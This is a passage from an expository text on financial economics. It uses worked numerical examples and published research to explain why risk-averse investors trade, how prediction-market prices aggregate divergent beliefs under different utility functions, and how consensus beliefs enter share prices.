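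Differences in wealth matter because they create differences in risk tolerance. Under CRRA utility, risk tolerance is wealth divided by γ, so Ann and Bob might have the same attitude to betting a given share of their wealth and still differ in risk tolerance because Bob is richer. If γ were 5 for both, tolerances of 40 and 120 would mean that Ann has $200 and Bob has $600.

Changes in wealth can also lead people to trade after prices move. Suppose an investor wants to keep 60% of their wealth in shares, and so holds $60 of shares and $40 of bonds. If share prices rise by 50%, the shares are worth $90 out of a total of $130, or about 69%. To get back to 60%, or $78, the investor sells $12 of shares.

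Someone has to buy the shares that the cautious investor wants to sell. If every investor wanted to keep 60% of their wealth in shares, they would all be trying to sell after the rise, and the price would have to change instead. But a bolder investor with $32 of their own might aim to hold 150% of it in shares, which means borrowing $16 to hold $48 of shares. After the 50% rise, this investor has $72 of shares and still owes $16, which leaves $56 of their own. To hold 150% of that, they need $84 of shares, so they want to buy exactly the $12 that the cautious investor wants to sell, even though both have the same view of what shares will do next.

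A need for cash is the simplest motive for trading to describe but the hardest to fit into the theory. Suppose Ann has already spent the $47.50 Bob paid her when an urgent $47 bill arrives. Her remaining half-share is worth $48.75 to her, but Bob, who already holds one and a half shares, would pay at most $47.08 for it. If Ann sells it to him for $47, she loses $1.75 in certainty-equivalent terms, and the price falls to $94 a share without any news about the company.

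But Ann would do better to borrow $47 and keep her half-share, if anyone would lend to her. Stapleton, Subrahmanyam and Zeng raise this objection in *Background Risk and Trading in a Full-Information Rational Expectations Economy* to models in which some investors trade shares only because they need cash. They write that it is unclear why those investors don't trade bonds instead, unless something in the market is not working properly. Need for cash is therefore a good explanation of trade by people who can't borrow or have nothing else to sell, but a poorer one of trade by large investment funds.

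### Why the trading stops

After Ann sells half a share to Bob, both value a little more of the share at 95, so they have no reason to trade again. New information does not change this, as long as both receive it and interpret it the same way. If they learn that the share's expected payoff has dropped to 90, both marginal valuations fall to 85. If the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30, Ann's valuation becomes 100 − (900 ÷ 40) × 0.5 and Bob's becomes 100 − (900 ÷ 120) × 1.5, both equal to 88.75. The price changes in each case, but no shares change hands.

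Borch's *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* compares insurers trading risks to two shoppers swapping purchases when they get home. If they shopped from a well-prepared list at a perfect supermarket, they have nothing to gain from a swap, but if they were hunting for bargains at a sale, they might gain a good deal. Borch thought the insurers' market was more like the sale.

In economists' standard model of share prices, which Robert Lucas published in 1978, investors live off dividends that vary at random. Lucas's investors are all identical, so they never trade. In *Asset Trading Volume with Dynamically Complete Markets and Heterogeneous Agents*, Judd, Kubler and Schmedders (2003) proved that in almost every economy of this type, investors with different attitudes to risk trade shares only once, at the start.

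Their result depends on the economy moving among a fixed, finite set of states. When investors share risk efficiently, each investor's consumption depends only on the current state. If there are enough different assets, each investor can choose a portfolio on the first day that pays for their consumption in every state, and never needs to change it.

For example, suppose one investor has log utility and another has CRRA utility with γ = 2. They will share a total wealth of $100, $200 or $300, and if it is $200 they will have $100 each. The ratio of their marginal utilities must be the same at every total, which gives the following division.

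| Total wealth | Log investor | Investor with γ = 2 | Log investor's part of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $62 | 55% |
| $200 | $100 | $100 | 67% |
| $300 | $170 | $130 | 72% |

The last column is the log investor's fraction of their combined risk tolerance. It rises because the log investor's risk tolerance grows faster as the two become richer. A fixed holding of shares and bonds cannot produce this division, because it would give the log investor the same part of each extra dollar, but a fixed portfolio that also includes options can. The log investor would borrow $23.60, own 61.8% of the total, and hold options on another 7.9% that pay out when the total exceeds $200. One round of trading is enough because there are three assets for three possible outcomes.

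### Models in which trading continues

If the two investors could trade only shares and bonds, the log investor would have to buy more shares as the market rose and sell some as it fell. Berrada, Hugonnier and Rindisbacher (2007), in *Heterogeneous preferences and equilibrium trading volume*, point out that the assumptions behind the one-trade result rule out dividend growth. In their model, dividends can grow indefinitely, and investors agree on every probability and can hold shares and a savings account. They show that with a single consumption good, fixed shareholdings are in general efficient only if all investors have CRRA utility with the same γ, so any difference in γ keeps investors trading.

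Bernard Dumas analysed such a pair in 1989, one investor with log utility and one with a different γ, who borrow from and lend to each other as wealth shifts between them. In 2002 Yeung Lewis Chan and Leonid Kogan modelled a population of investors with different values of γ. In their model a rising market moves wealth towards the less risk-averse investors, who own more shares, so the risk premium shrinks in good times. The premium in a price can therefore change from year to year even if no investor's beliefs or attitude to risk change.

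Trading also continues when people's circumstances outside the market keep changing in ways that no contract covers. *Asset trading volume in infinite-horizon economies with dynamically complete markets* (Bossaerts and Zame, 2006) showed that the one-trade result of Judd and colleagues no longer holds if individual incomes do not follow the same repeating pattern as dividends, even if total income does.

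In the model that Stapleton and colleagues use, everyone starts out identical. Each person has income from a job or a house that they cannot sell, and this income varies independently of the stock market. Halfway through, people learn more about their own future income, and those with better news buy shares from those with worse news.

Suppose that everyone has log utility and owns one share of the same stock, which is equally likely to pay $50 or $150, and that there is no interest. Half of them learn that they will earn $70, and the other half learn that they will earn $30. The price is then $83.33. Each higher earner borrows $12.50 from a lower earner to buy 0.15 of that person's share. The higher earners end up with $115 or $230, and the lower earners with $85 or $170. Everyone will now have twice as much if the share does well as if it does badly, so no further exchange would help. If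 anyone's job prospects change, trading will start again, even if nobody has learned anything about the share.

In a third kind of model, with overlapping generations, workers save by buying shares and sell them when they retire to people who were too young to trade, or not yet born, when trading began. This motive for trade never runs out, but it produces little trade each year. If each generation kept its shares for 30 years, about 3% of them would change hands each year.

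Judd and colleagues concluded from their result that heavy trading must have other causes. Disagreement is an obvious candidate. Aldrich (2012), in *Trading Volume in General Equilibrium with Complete Markets*, found that investors with different beliefs trade in large amounts even in markets where they could insure against every state, and that they trade more when prices move.

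## When traders disagree about an event's probability, what does the price equal?

Suppose three traders with $100 each give an event a 20%, a 30% and a 90% chance of happening, which averages to 46.7%. The event affects them only through the contracts they buy, so none has anything to hedge. The contracts pay out almost at once, there are no fees, and nobody changes their mind on seeing the price. Each trader takes the price as given, which is more realistic if each stands for a thousand smaller traders with the same belief.

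The exchange creates Yes and No contracts in pairs, so the market clears when traders want equal numbers of the two. A trader with nothing to hedge buys Yes if they think the event's probability is above the price and No if they think it is below. How many they buy depends on their attitude to risk, so different attitudes lead to different prices.

| Attitude to risk | 20% trader buys | 30% trader buys | 90% trader buys | Price of Yes |
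|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, spends up to $100 | 150 No | 150 No | 300 Yes | 33.3 cents |
| Log utility | 107 No | 67 No | 174 Yes | 46.7 cents |
| CARA, risk tolerance of 40 | 55 No | 33 No | 88 Yes | 49.7 cents |

### Risk-neutral traders

Because the traders are risk-neutral, each spends the whole $100 on whichever contract they think is underpriced. At a price p between 30 and 90 cents, the optimist buys 100/p Yes contracts and the other two together buy 200/(1 − p) No contracts. These numbers are equal when p is one-third of a dollar.

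The price of 33.3 cents depends only on which traders' beliefs are above it and which are below. If the optimist gave the event a 40% or a 99% chance instead of 90%, the price would still be 33.3 cents, although the average belief would be 30% or 49.7%, respectively. If the middle trader's belief rose from 30%, the price would stay at 33.3 cents until that belief passed 33.3%. Between 33.3% and 66.7%, the price would equal the middle trader's belief, because that trader would be indifferent between the two contracts and would buy just enough of one to balance the market. Above 66.7%, the price would stay at 66.7 cents.

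Manski's general rule is that the price equals the fraction of all the money that belongs to traders whose beliefs are above the price. Here that fraction is one-third, so at a price of 33.3 cents, two-thirds of the money belongs to traders with beliefs below 33.3%. The price is therefore a quantile of traders' beliefs weighted by money, meaning a point with a given fraction of the money below it. Manski derived the rule for a very large population, and *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proved it for a finite number of traders.

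The economist Mukhtar Ali had found the same condition in 1977 for races between two horses. In pari-mutuel betting, the track divides all the money bet among the winners, so a horse's price is the fraction of the money bet on it. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had studied such pools as a way of combining opinions in 1959, and called some of the results pathological. For example, if two bettors with equal budgets gave a horse chances of 60% and 90%, the price would be 60 cents, the same as if both had given it 60%.

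When traders are risk-neutral, the price therefore sets only wide limits on their average belief. With three traders and a price of 33.3 cents, two beliefs are at or below the price and one is at or above it. The average is lowest, at 11.1%, if two traders think the event is impossible and the third gives it just over 33.3%. It is highest, at 55.6%, if two traders are just below 33.3% and the third is certain. Manski proves that the average lies between p² and 2p − p² for any price p, so a price of 50 cents is consistent with any average from 25% to 75%.

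Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders revise their beliefs towards it without crossing it. If our three traders each moved halfway to 33.3%, the average belief would fall from 46.7% to 40%, but the price would not change.

Traders' attitudes to risk can determine whether a price is above or below 50 cents, which matters to anyone who bases decisions on that threshold. Airiau and colleagues consider five traders with equal budgets and beliefs of 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The price is 40 cents if the traders are risk-neutral and 52 cents if they have log utility. In their model, the outcome priced above 50 cents is the one that would win a simple majority vote if traders are risk-neutral, or a vote weighted by how far each trader's belief is from 50% if they have log utility.

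### Log utility and the wealth-weighted average

Few people would put all their money on a contract because they thought it slightly cheap. With log utility and no outside stake, the demand formula from He and Treich becomes

a = w(b − p) / [ p(1 − p) ],

where w is wealth, b is belief and a negative number means buying No. Demand is now proportional to the gap between belief and price. A trader who buys Yes spends a fraction (b − p)/(1 − p) of their wealth, which gamblers call the Kelly rule. At 46.7 cents, the optimist spends $81.25 of the $100, and the other two spend $57.14 and $35.71.

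The market clears when the demands add up to zero. Every demand has the same p(1 − p) underneath, so this cancels, and

p = sum of (wealth × belief) / total wealth.

If the traders have equal wealth, the price equals the simple average of their beliefs, 46.7 cents. This result comes closest to supporting the phrase "the market believes". Gjerstad derived it in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004), and Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived it in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), both in response to the first draft of Manski's paper.

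But the average is weighted by wealth. If the optimist has $300 instead of $100, the price is (20 + 30 + 270) ÷ 500, or 64 cents, even though nobody's belief has changed and most of the traders still think the event unlikely. In He and Treich's formula, the gap between the price and the simple average of beliefs is the covariance between belief and wealth, divided by average wealth, which here is 17.3 points. The gap disappears if wealth is unrelated to belief, as Gjerstad assumes and as Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume in their simplest model. This may be roughly true in a market with thousands of traders of similar size, but it is unlikely where a few people supply most of the money.

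Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs may even forecast better than a simple one, if traders who judge well grow richer over time. It would still be a worse summary of what traders think.

### Constant absolute risk aversion and the average of log-odds

With CARA utility, the number of contracts at which a trader stops buying is

a = T × [ ln( b/(1 − b) ) − ln( p/(1 − p) ) ],

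where T is risk tolerance. The ratio b/(1 − b) is the odds, so a belief of 90% is odds of 9 and a belief of 20% is odds of 0.25. Their logarithms are the log-odds. A CARA trader's demand is proportional to the gap between the log-odds of their belief and the log-odds of the price.

If traders have equal risk tolerances, the log-odds of the market-clearing price equal the average of the traders' log-odds. Our traders' log-odds are −1.386, −0.847 and 2.197, which average −0.012, for a price of 49.7 cents. Doubling or halving everyone's risk tolerance would change how much they trade but not the price. Wealth does not enter the formula, so giving the optimist another $200 would not change the price either, though it would raise the price to 60 cents in the risk-neutral market.

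When risk tolerances differ, each trader's log-odds count in proportion to their risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, express this as a weighted geometric mean, a product of beliefs raised to powers, rescaled so that the Yes and No prices add up to one. An example from He and Treich fits Ann and Bob, whose risk tolerances are 40 and 120. If Ann gave an event a 10% chance and Bob gave it 90%, the price would be 75 cents. If they swapped beliefs, it would be 25 cents, although the average belief is 50% in both cases.

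Statisticians had long used this geometric mean, called the logarithmic opinion pool, to combine experts' forecasts, but they had no agreed way to choose the weights. Simon French objected in 1985 that calling one expert twice as good as another is "a figure of speech, not an arithmetic statement". In a market of CARA traders, the weights have a definite meaning because they are the traders' risk tolerances. A trader with a high risk tolerance may still be a poor forecaster, so a statistician might not want these weights.

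Pennock and Wellman also prove that a group of CARA traders buys and sells exactly as a single trader would if that trader's belief equaled the market price and their risk tolerance equaled the sum of the group's. Our three traders together act like one person with a belief of 49.7% and a risk tolerance of 120, though none of the three holds that belief.

The three rules differ most when someone is nearly certain. In this table, the other two traders keep their beliefs of 20% and 30%.

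| Optimist's belief | Risk-neutral price | Log-utility price | CARA price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| 99% | 33.3 | 49.7 | 68.7 |
| 99.9% | 33.3 | 50.0 | 82.6 |

If one trader's belief rises from 99% to 99.9%, the average belief hardly changes, but that trader's odds rise about tenfold. A CARA trader with no borrowing limit would therefore buy many more contracts. In a real market, the trader would run out of money before buying that many.

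### When is the price always the average belief?

He and Treich prove that if all traders have the same wealth and the same utility function, log utility is the only utility function that makes the price equal the average belief however the beliefs are distributed.

The proof considers a small disagreement in which half the traders are slightly above some average belief and half are equally far below it. If the price equals the average, the first group's purchases must match the second group's sales. This happens for every average only if demand is linear in belief, which requires 1/u′(w), the reciprocal of marginal utility, to be linear in wealth. Only the logarithm of wealth, or of wealth plus a constant, has that property. For CRRA utility the reciprocal is w^γ, which is linear only when γ is 1.

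The theorem rules out only a general guarantee, so other utility functions can still make the price equal the average belief for particular sets of beliefs. In one of He and Treich's examples, some traders put the probability at 10% and the rest put it at 90%. If γ is 2, the price equals the average belief regardless of the sizes of the two groups.

The theorem also extends to events with more than two outcomes, where other utility functions can produce an odd result. Suppose two CARA traders agree that horse A has a 40% chance of winning a race. One gives horse B 10% and horse C 50%, and the other gives B 50% and C 10%. If they can bet on each horse separately, a contract on A costs 47 cents, seven cents more than their shared probability implies. They bet against each other on B and C, and each expects to win that bet if A loses. Each therefore expects to be richer if A loses, and so values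 a dollar more if A wins. If the only contracts were on whether A wins, the price would be 40 cents. So the price of one contract can depend on which other contracts the exchange offers, even if nobody disagrees about the event itself.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Researchers have often found that bets on unlikely outcomes, such as a win for an outsider in a horse race, cost more than the outcomes' true frequency justifies, and that bets on likely outcomes cost less. Ali attributed this favourite-longshot bias to bettors' enjoyment of risk. Gjerstad found that puzzling, since most people dislike risk, and showed that mildly risk-averse traders can produce the same pattern.

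Suppose risk-neutral traders have equal budgets and their beliefs range evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. At a price of 10 cents, half of them would buy Yes and half would buy No. But $90 buys 900 Yes contracts and only 100 No contracts, so the price rises until the two sides want equal numbers of contracts. This happens at 16.7 cents, where one-sixth of the traders buy Yes and five-sixths buy No. The price ends up above the average belief because traders betting against an unlikely event have to put up most of a dollar for each contract, so they run out of money sooner.

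CARA traders push the price the other way. A trader who gives the event a 1% chance is much further from 10% in log-odds than one who gives it 19%, and so trades more. With the same beliefs, the price is 7.6 cents. The table shows the price in cents when beliefs are spread evenly over a 20-point range centered on each of three averages.

| Beliefs range from | Average belief | Risk-neutral price | Log-utility price | CARA price |
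|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 10% | 16.7 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 to 40% | 30% | 33.3 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| 40 to 60% | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

He and Treich give the exact condition for which side of the average belief the price falls on when beliefs are symmetric around that average. The price always lies between the average and 50 cents when 1/u′ flattens out as wealth rises, which for CRRA utility means a γ below 1. The price lies further from 50 cents than the average does when 1/u′ steepens, as it does for CARA utility or for CRRA utility with a γ above 1. Gjerstad had already proved the CRRA result for most values of γ.

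The condition compares prices with average beliefs, so it can explain the gap between prices and frequencies at racetracks only if the average belief is accurate. The explanation also depends on the symmetry. If three-quarters of the traders put the probability at 10% and the rest put it at 90%, the average is 30%, but with a γ of 0.5 the price is 27.2 cents, so the unlikely event is underpriced. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen have a different explanation, in which traders have private information and prices respond to it too little.

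### How large is the gap in practice?

In a 2004 first draft, Manski asked what logical basis there is for reading a price as a probability. He answered that a 50-cent price allows any average belief from 25% to 75%, which seemed to leave little basis for that reading. Gjerstad, as well as Wolfers and Zitzewitz, replied that this range depends on two unlikely assumptions.

One assumption is that traders bet everything they have. But a trader with a risk aversion γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which Gjerstad cites as typical estimates, bets more when the gap between belief and price is larger. Wolfers and Zitzewitz plotted demand against belief for several utility functions, and almost all were close to straight lines for beliefs within 10 to 20 points of the price. If demand were exactly linear, the price would equal the average belief, so nearly linear demand puts the price close to that average.

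Manski's extreme cases depend on how beliefs are distributed. For a price of 40 cents to go with an average belief of 64%, two-fifths of the traders must be certain of the event and the rest must give it a chance just under 40%. For the average to be 16%, three-fifths must think the event impossible and the rest must give it a chance just over 40%. Gjerstad thought it more plausible that beliefs would cluster around a single peak. In his calculations, when they did so over a range of 60 to 100 percentage points and relative risk aversion (γ) was between 0.68 and 0.97, the price was always within 0.8 cents of the average belief.

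Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran similar simulations with risk aversion (γ) set at 0, one-third, 1, 3 and 20, and with beliefs spread evenly over 10 points and then over 20. With the narrower spread, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. The gap grew with the spread but remained small at ordinary levels of risk aversion, and was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. They concluded that Manski's case was a worst case.

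When traders' beliefs are symmetric around 50%, the price equals the average belief, 50%. Every trader who gives the event a 60% chance is matched by one who gives it a 40% chance, and so a 60% chance of not happening. The Yes and No sides of the market are then mirror images, so they must have the same price. He and Treich prove that this holds for any utility function that all the traders share, as long as only one price clears the market.

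Manski seems to contradict this because he asks a different question. He wrote that prices near 50 cents provide the least information about average beliefs and prices near zero or one dollar provide the most. He asks which averages are possible if nothing is known about the distribution of beliefs, and the range of possible averages is widest near 50 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz ask which averages are likely if beliefs cluster, and clustered beliefs are close to symmetric near 50 cents.

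Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the better case on the practical question. Even with the γ of 50 that Cochrane needed to explain share returns, the price would be close to the CARA price, which is 2.4 cents from the average in the worst row of the table above. Manski accepted in the published version that his results apply to real markets only with caution, and that log utility leads to a different rule. But he kept his main point, that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together, and the simulations don't refute it.

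The reassuring result does not carry over to our three traders, whose beliefs form two camps. With CRRA utility, the price is 33.3 cents if γ is 0, 42.3 if it is 0.5, 46.7 if it is 1 and 48.8 if it is 2, and it approaches the CARA price of 49.7 as γ rises further. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that their result may fail when beliefs are this divided. Wealth matters just as much as risk aversion. Giving the optimist another $200 moved the log-utility price by 17 cents, slightly more than the difference between the risk-neutral and CARA prices. The simulations assume that wealth is unrelated to belief.

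### Markets with an automated market maker

Small prediction markets, such as those some companies run for their employees, often have too few traders for direct trades between them to work well, so the organiser provides an automated market maker. This program will always buy or sell, at a price that rises as it sells Yes contracts and falls as it buys them back.

The most widely studied pricing rule is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The organiser chooses a starting price and a liquidity parameter, b, which no longer denotes a belief. Each time the program sells b Yes contracts, the odds implied by its price rise by a factor of about 2.72. If the price starts at 20 cents and b is 10, buying ten contracts costs $2.95 in total and raises the price to 40 cents. If b were 40, the same purchase would raise the price only to 24 cents. A larger b makes trading easier but increases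 the organiser's maximum loss, which in this example is $16 when b is 10 and $64 when b is 40.

A market maker that uses this rule trades exactly like a CARA trader whose belief is the starting price and whose risk tolerance is b. So if the human traders also have CARA utility, the final price is an average of log-odds that includes the market maker's. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proves that the price converges to this average whatever order the traders arrive in, as long as each keeps coming back. With our three traders and a starting price of 20 cents, the price would settle at 47.1 cents if b were 10 and at 41.2 cents if b were 40, compared with 49.7 cents without the market maker.

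Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017) call this difference market-maker bias in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* and show that it is roughly proportional to b when b is small. An organiser can reduce the bias by lowering b, but each visitor can then buy fewer contracts before the price reaches their marginal valuation, so the market needs more trades to settle. If it closes early, the price may still be far from the level at which it would have settled.

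With other utility functions, the order in which traders arrive also affects the final price. *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (Sethi and Vaughan, 2015) gives an example with two traders who have $10 each, a γ of 2 and beliefs of 20% and 90%. The starting price is 60 cents and b is 10. The price settles at 59 cents if the pessimist trades first and at 58 cents if the optimist does. The order changes the price each trader gets and therefore their wealth, which changes how much risk they will take.

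Trades along the way can be misleading about traders' beliefs. In another of their examples, a trader who believes the probability is 70% buys contracts after a pessimist has pushed the price down, then sells some when the price recovers, even though it is still below 70 cents. The trader sells because each extra contract is worth less to someone who already holds many.

The final price can even lie outside the range of the traders' beliefs. Sethi and Vaughan describe two traders who put an event's probability at 55% and 40%, in a market where the price starts at 64 cents. The first trader sells, then the second sells and pushes the price down to 54 cents. The first trader now thinks the contract is slightly cheap, and would also lose money if the event happened, so that trader buys back enough to raise the price above 55 cents. The price settles at 55.8 cents, higher than either trader's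 belief. This cannot happen if the starting price is between the lowest and highest beliefs.

For most purposes these effects are small. Sethi and Vaughan simulated 100 markets of five log-utility traders, with budgets between $10 and $20 and a starting price of 50 cents. They compared the final price with a weighted average of the traders' beliefs that counts the starting price as one more belief, weighted by the most the organiser could lose. The average difference was 0.9 points, or 2.3 points if they left the starting price out.

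The order of trading affects the price more when traders are few and less risk-averse. Yu and colleagues simulated a market with three possible outcomes and two traders, who had $8 and $12. With a risk aversion (γ) of 0.5, reversing the order changed the price of the first outcome by less than a tenth of a cent. With a γ of 0.3, it changed the price from 44.5 to 48.0 cents. They also prove that when traders arrive at random, and their beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution, the effect of the order disappears as the number of traders grows.

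## Whose forecast does a share price reflect?

Event contracts come in pairs, so the traders as a group carry no risk. But someone must own every share a company has issued, so shareholders as a group bear the risk that the company does badly. When traders disagree, the share price is therefore an average of their forecasts, minus a discount that compensates shareholders for that risk.

### The average forecast and the risk premium

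Suppose again that traders have CARA utility, think of the payoff as a bell curve and take the price as given, but that each has their own expected payoff and variance. Each buys until their marginal valuation equals the price, so

shares wanted = (risk tolerance ÷ variance) × (expected payoff − price).

The fraction in the first bracket is how many more shares the trader wants each time the price falls by one dollar. It is 40 ÷ 400, or 0.1, for Ann and 120 ÷ 400, or 0.3, for Bob. If we call it the trader's weight, add up everyone's demand and set the total equal to the number of shares that exist, we get

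price = sum of (weight × expected payoff) / sum of weights − number of shares / sum of weights.

The share price is a weighted average of forecasts minus a risk premium, which grows in proportion to the number of shares. If the payoff is a year away, this difference is divided by one plus the interest rate.

John Lintner modeled this kind of market in *The Aggregation of Investor's Diverse Judgments and Preferences* (1969). Earlier models of share prices, including his own, had assumed that all investors hold the same beliefs. Chiarella, Dieci and He, in *Do Heterogeneous Beliefs Diversify Market Risk?*, credit Lintner as the first to let investors differ about both expected payoffs and risks, and suggest that his article got little attention because of its heavy notation. They derive a more general version of the formula above for many assets at once.

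### Ann the optimist sells to Bob the pessimist

Suppose Ann now expects the share to pay 101 and Bob expects 99. As before, each owns one share, the standard deviation is 20, and their risk tolerances are 40 and 120. Neither changes their forecast after seeing what the other does.

Bob's forecast has three times the weight of Ann's, so the weighted average is 99.50. Subtracting the risk premium of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 gives a price of 94.50, which is below both forecasts and their simple average of 100. At that price, Ann wants 0.1 × 6.50 = 0.65 of a share and Bob wants 0.3 × 4.50 = 1.35. Ann therefore sells Bob 0.35 of a share, even though she is more optimistic.

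Both are better off by their own reckoning. In certainty-equivalent terms, Ann gains 0.61 and Bob gains 0.20.

Chiarella and colleagues split each investor's holding into two parts, which makes it easier to see why the optimist sells. One part is the investor's portion of the total risk, which is half a share for Ann and one and a half for Bob. The other is a bet on the investor's own opinion, which depends on how far their forecast is from the weighted average. Ann's forecast is 1.50 above the average, so she wants 0.15 of a share more than her portion, and Bob wants 0.15 less. Ann would sell half a share if she were only sharing the risk, but her higher forecast makes her want to keep 0.15 of it, so she sells 0.35.

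The table shows what happens as the disagreement changes. The simple average of the two forecasts is 100 in every row.

| Ann expects | Bob expects | Price | Ann's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 101 | 95.50 | sells 0.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.00 | sells 0.50 |
| 101 | 99 | 94.50 | sells 0.35 |
| 103.33 | 96.67 | 93.33 | none |
| 110 | 90 | 90.00 | buys 1 |

Ann sells in the first three rows, whether she is more pessimistic than Bob, agrees with him or is more optimistic, so the direction of the trade does not show which of them is more optimistic. They can also disagree and have no reason to trade, as in the fourth row, where their forecasts differ by 6.67.

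Chiarella and colleagues also conclude that if forecasts spread out while their weighted average stays the same, the price does not change but trading increases. They are right about the price. If Ann expected 103 and Bob 99, the weighted average would be 100 and the price would be 95, as if they agreed. But trading would fall from 0.5 of a share to 0.2. Their claim about trading holds if the investors have already shared the risk between them. If Ann had started with half a share and Bob with one and a half, the same disagreement would lead Ann to buy 0.3 of a share.

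### How far below the forecasts?

A premium of 5 is large because two people bear all the risk. If a thousand pairs like Ann and Bob could buy the same two shares, and the payoff were unrelated to their other wealth, the sum of the weights would be 400 and the premium would be half a cent. The price would be almost exactly the weighted average forecast of 99.50.

Spreading shares among more people cannot remove the risk of a recession, because a recession affects nearly all companies at once. So the share price of a small firm whose fortunes depend little on the wider economy may be close to the weighted average forecast, while the price of an index of the whole market could be below almost everybody's forecast.

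### Confident traders count for more

A trader's weight is risk tolerance divided by variance, so a trader who is surer of the payoff has more influence on the price. Suppose Ann still expects 101 but now puts the standard deviation at 10 instead of 20. Her variance falls to 100, which raises her weight from 0.1 to 0.4, above Bob's 0.3. The weighted average forecast becomes 100.14, the premium falls to 2.86 and the price is 97.29. Ann now buys 0.49 of a share from Bob instead of selling.

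Most of the rise in the price, 2.14 out of 2.79, comes from the smaller premium rather than the greater weight on Ann's forecast. In this formula, a trader's confidence has the same effect on the price whether or not it is justified.

Disagreement about risk can itself raise the price. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect a share to pay 100, but Ann estimates the variance at 100 and Bob at 400. The price is 97.14. Their average estimate of the variance, weighted by risk tolerance, is 325. If both held that estimate, the price would be 95.94. The price is higher when they disagree because Ann, who thinks the share is safer, ends up owning more of it. Chiarella and colleagues prove that disagreement about risk always raises the price if the assets' payoffs are unrelated and the average is weighted by risk tolerance. With other weights, it still does if the less confident investor is risk-averse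 enough.

Chiarella and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Edward Miller's 1977 claim that shares people disagree about tend to be overpriced. Miller's own explanation was that pessimists often cannot sell short. Chiarella and colleagues cite a finding by Diether and others that shares on which analysts' earnings forecasts differ more go on to earn lower returns. That finding fits Miller's claim but is weak support for their explanation, which depends on disagreement about the variance of the payoff. Analysts who forecast different earnings disagree about the expected payoff. The wider evidence on disagreement and returns is mixed, according to *Belief Dispersion in the Stock Market*.

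### Replacing the market with one investor

As with event contracts, a group of CARA traders sets the same price as one investor would. For Ann and Bob, that investor expects 99.50 and has a risk tolerance of 160. Economists call this hypothetical investor the representative investor, and call the belief that reproduces the market price the consensus belief. The word "consensus" is misleading, since Ann and Bob have not agreed on anything and neither expects 99.50. But the idea is convenient, because most models of share prices have just one investor, and a consensus belief would let economists keep using them when people disagree.

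*Whom should we believe?* (Gollier, 2006) shows that when a group shares risk efficiently, each person's influence on the consensus belief depends on how much of the risk they bear. For example, if Ann has a quarter of the group's risk tolerance, she bears a quarter of its risk. If she considers one state of the world 1% likelier than another, and Bob considers the two equally likely, the consensus belief makes the first state 0.25% likelier. Someone who bears none of the risk has no influence on the consensus, however good their judgement.

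These weights are fixed with CARA utility, but with most other utility functions they change as people become richer or poorer. In the earlier example of a log investor and one with a γ of 2, the log investor bore 55% of the risk of the next dollar when their combined wealth was $100, and 72% when it was $300. If the two disagreed slightly, those percentages would also be the weights on the log investor's opinion. The consensus would therefore move towards that investor's view as the pair became richer, even if neither changed their mind. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011) find the same effect over time in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, where the market's overall optimism and risk aversion vary while every individual's stay constant.

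Gollier proves that the weights do not depend on the group's wealth if and only if each person's risk tolerance rises by the same amount for every extra dollar they have. This is true if everyone has CARA utility (a rise of zero), if everyone has log utility (one dollar), or if everyone has CRRA utility with the same γ (1/γ dollars).

### Why a consensus belief may not be enough

Even then, a single belief may not reproduce every price. Suppose two investors each have $100 to spend today and will each have $100 next year, whether or not there is a boom. Both have a γ of 2 and don't mind waiting. If both gave a boom a 50% chance, a dollar paid next year only if there is a boom would cost 50 cents today, and so would a dollar paid only if there isn't, so a sure dollar next year would cost one dollar.

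Now suppose one trader thinks the chance of a boom is 80% and the other thinks it is 20%. They bet with each other until the optimist will have $133.33 in a boom and $66.67 otherwise, and the pessimist will have $66.67 in a boom and $133.33 otherwise. The optimist then values another dollar in a boom at 0.8 × (100 ÷ 133.33)², or 45 cents, and the pessimist values it at 0.2 × (100 ÷ 66.67)², also 45 cents. Both also value another dollar at 45 cents if there is no boom, so a sure dollar costs only 90 cents.

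The two cheaper dollars cost the same, so the consensus probability must be 50%. But an ordinary investor who believed the probability was 50% would pay a full dollar for the sure dollar. It sells for less because each investor expects to win the bet and have $120 next year on average. Both want to borrow against those winnings, but they cannot both do so, and the interest rate rises to 11%, at which point neither wants to borrow.

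Economists call this gap aggregation bias and have proposed different ways to allow for it. Jouini and Napp (2007), in *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, keep a consensus belief weighted by risk tolerance and add a discount factor, which here would be 0.9. In the standard cases, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the spread of beliefs. Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire, in *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets*, change the representative investor's wealth instead. In the example, each person would have $105.41 next year instead of $100, so an extra dollar would be worth 45 cents in each state. For utility functions that meet Gollier's condition, they prove that the adjustment is upward when risk tolerance rises by less than a dollar per extra dollar of wealth, and that log utility needs no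 adjustment.

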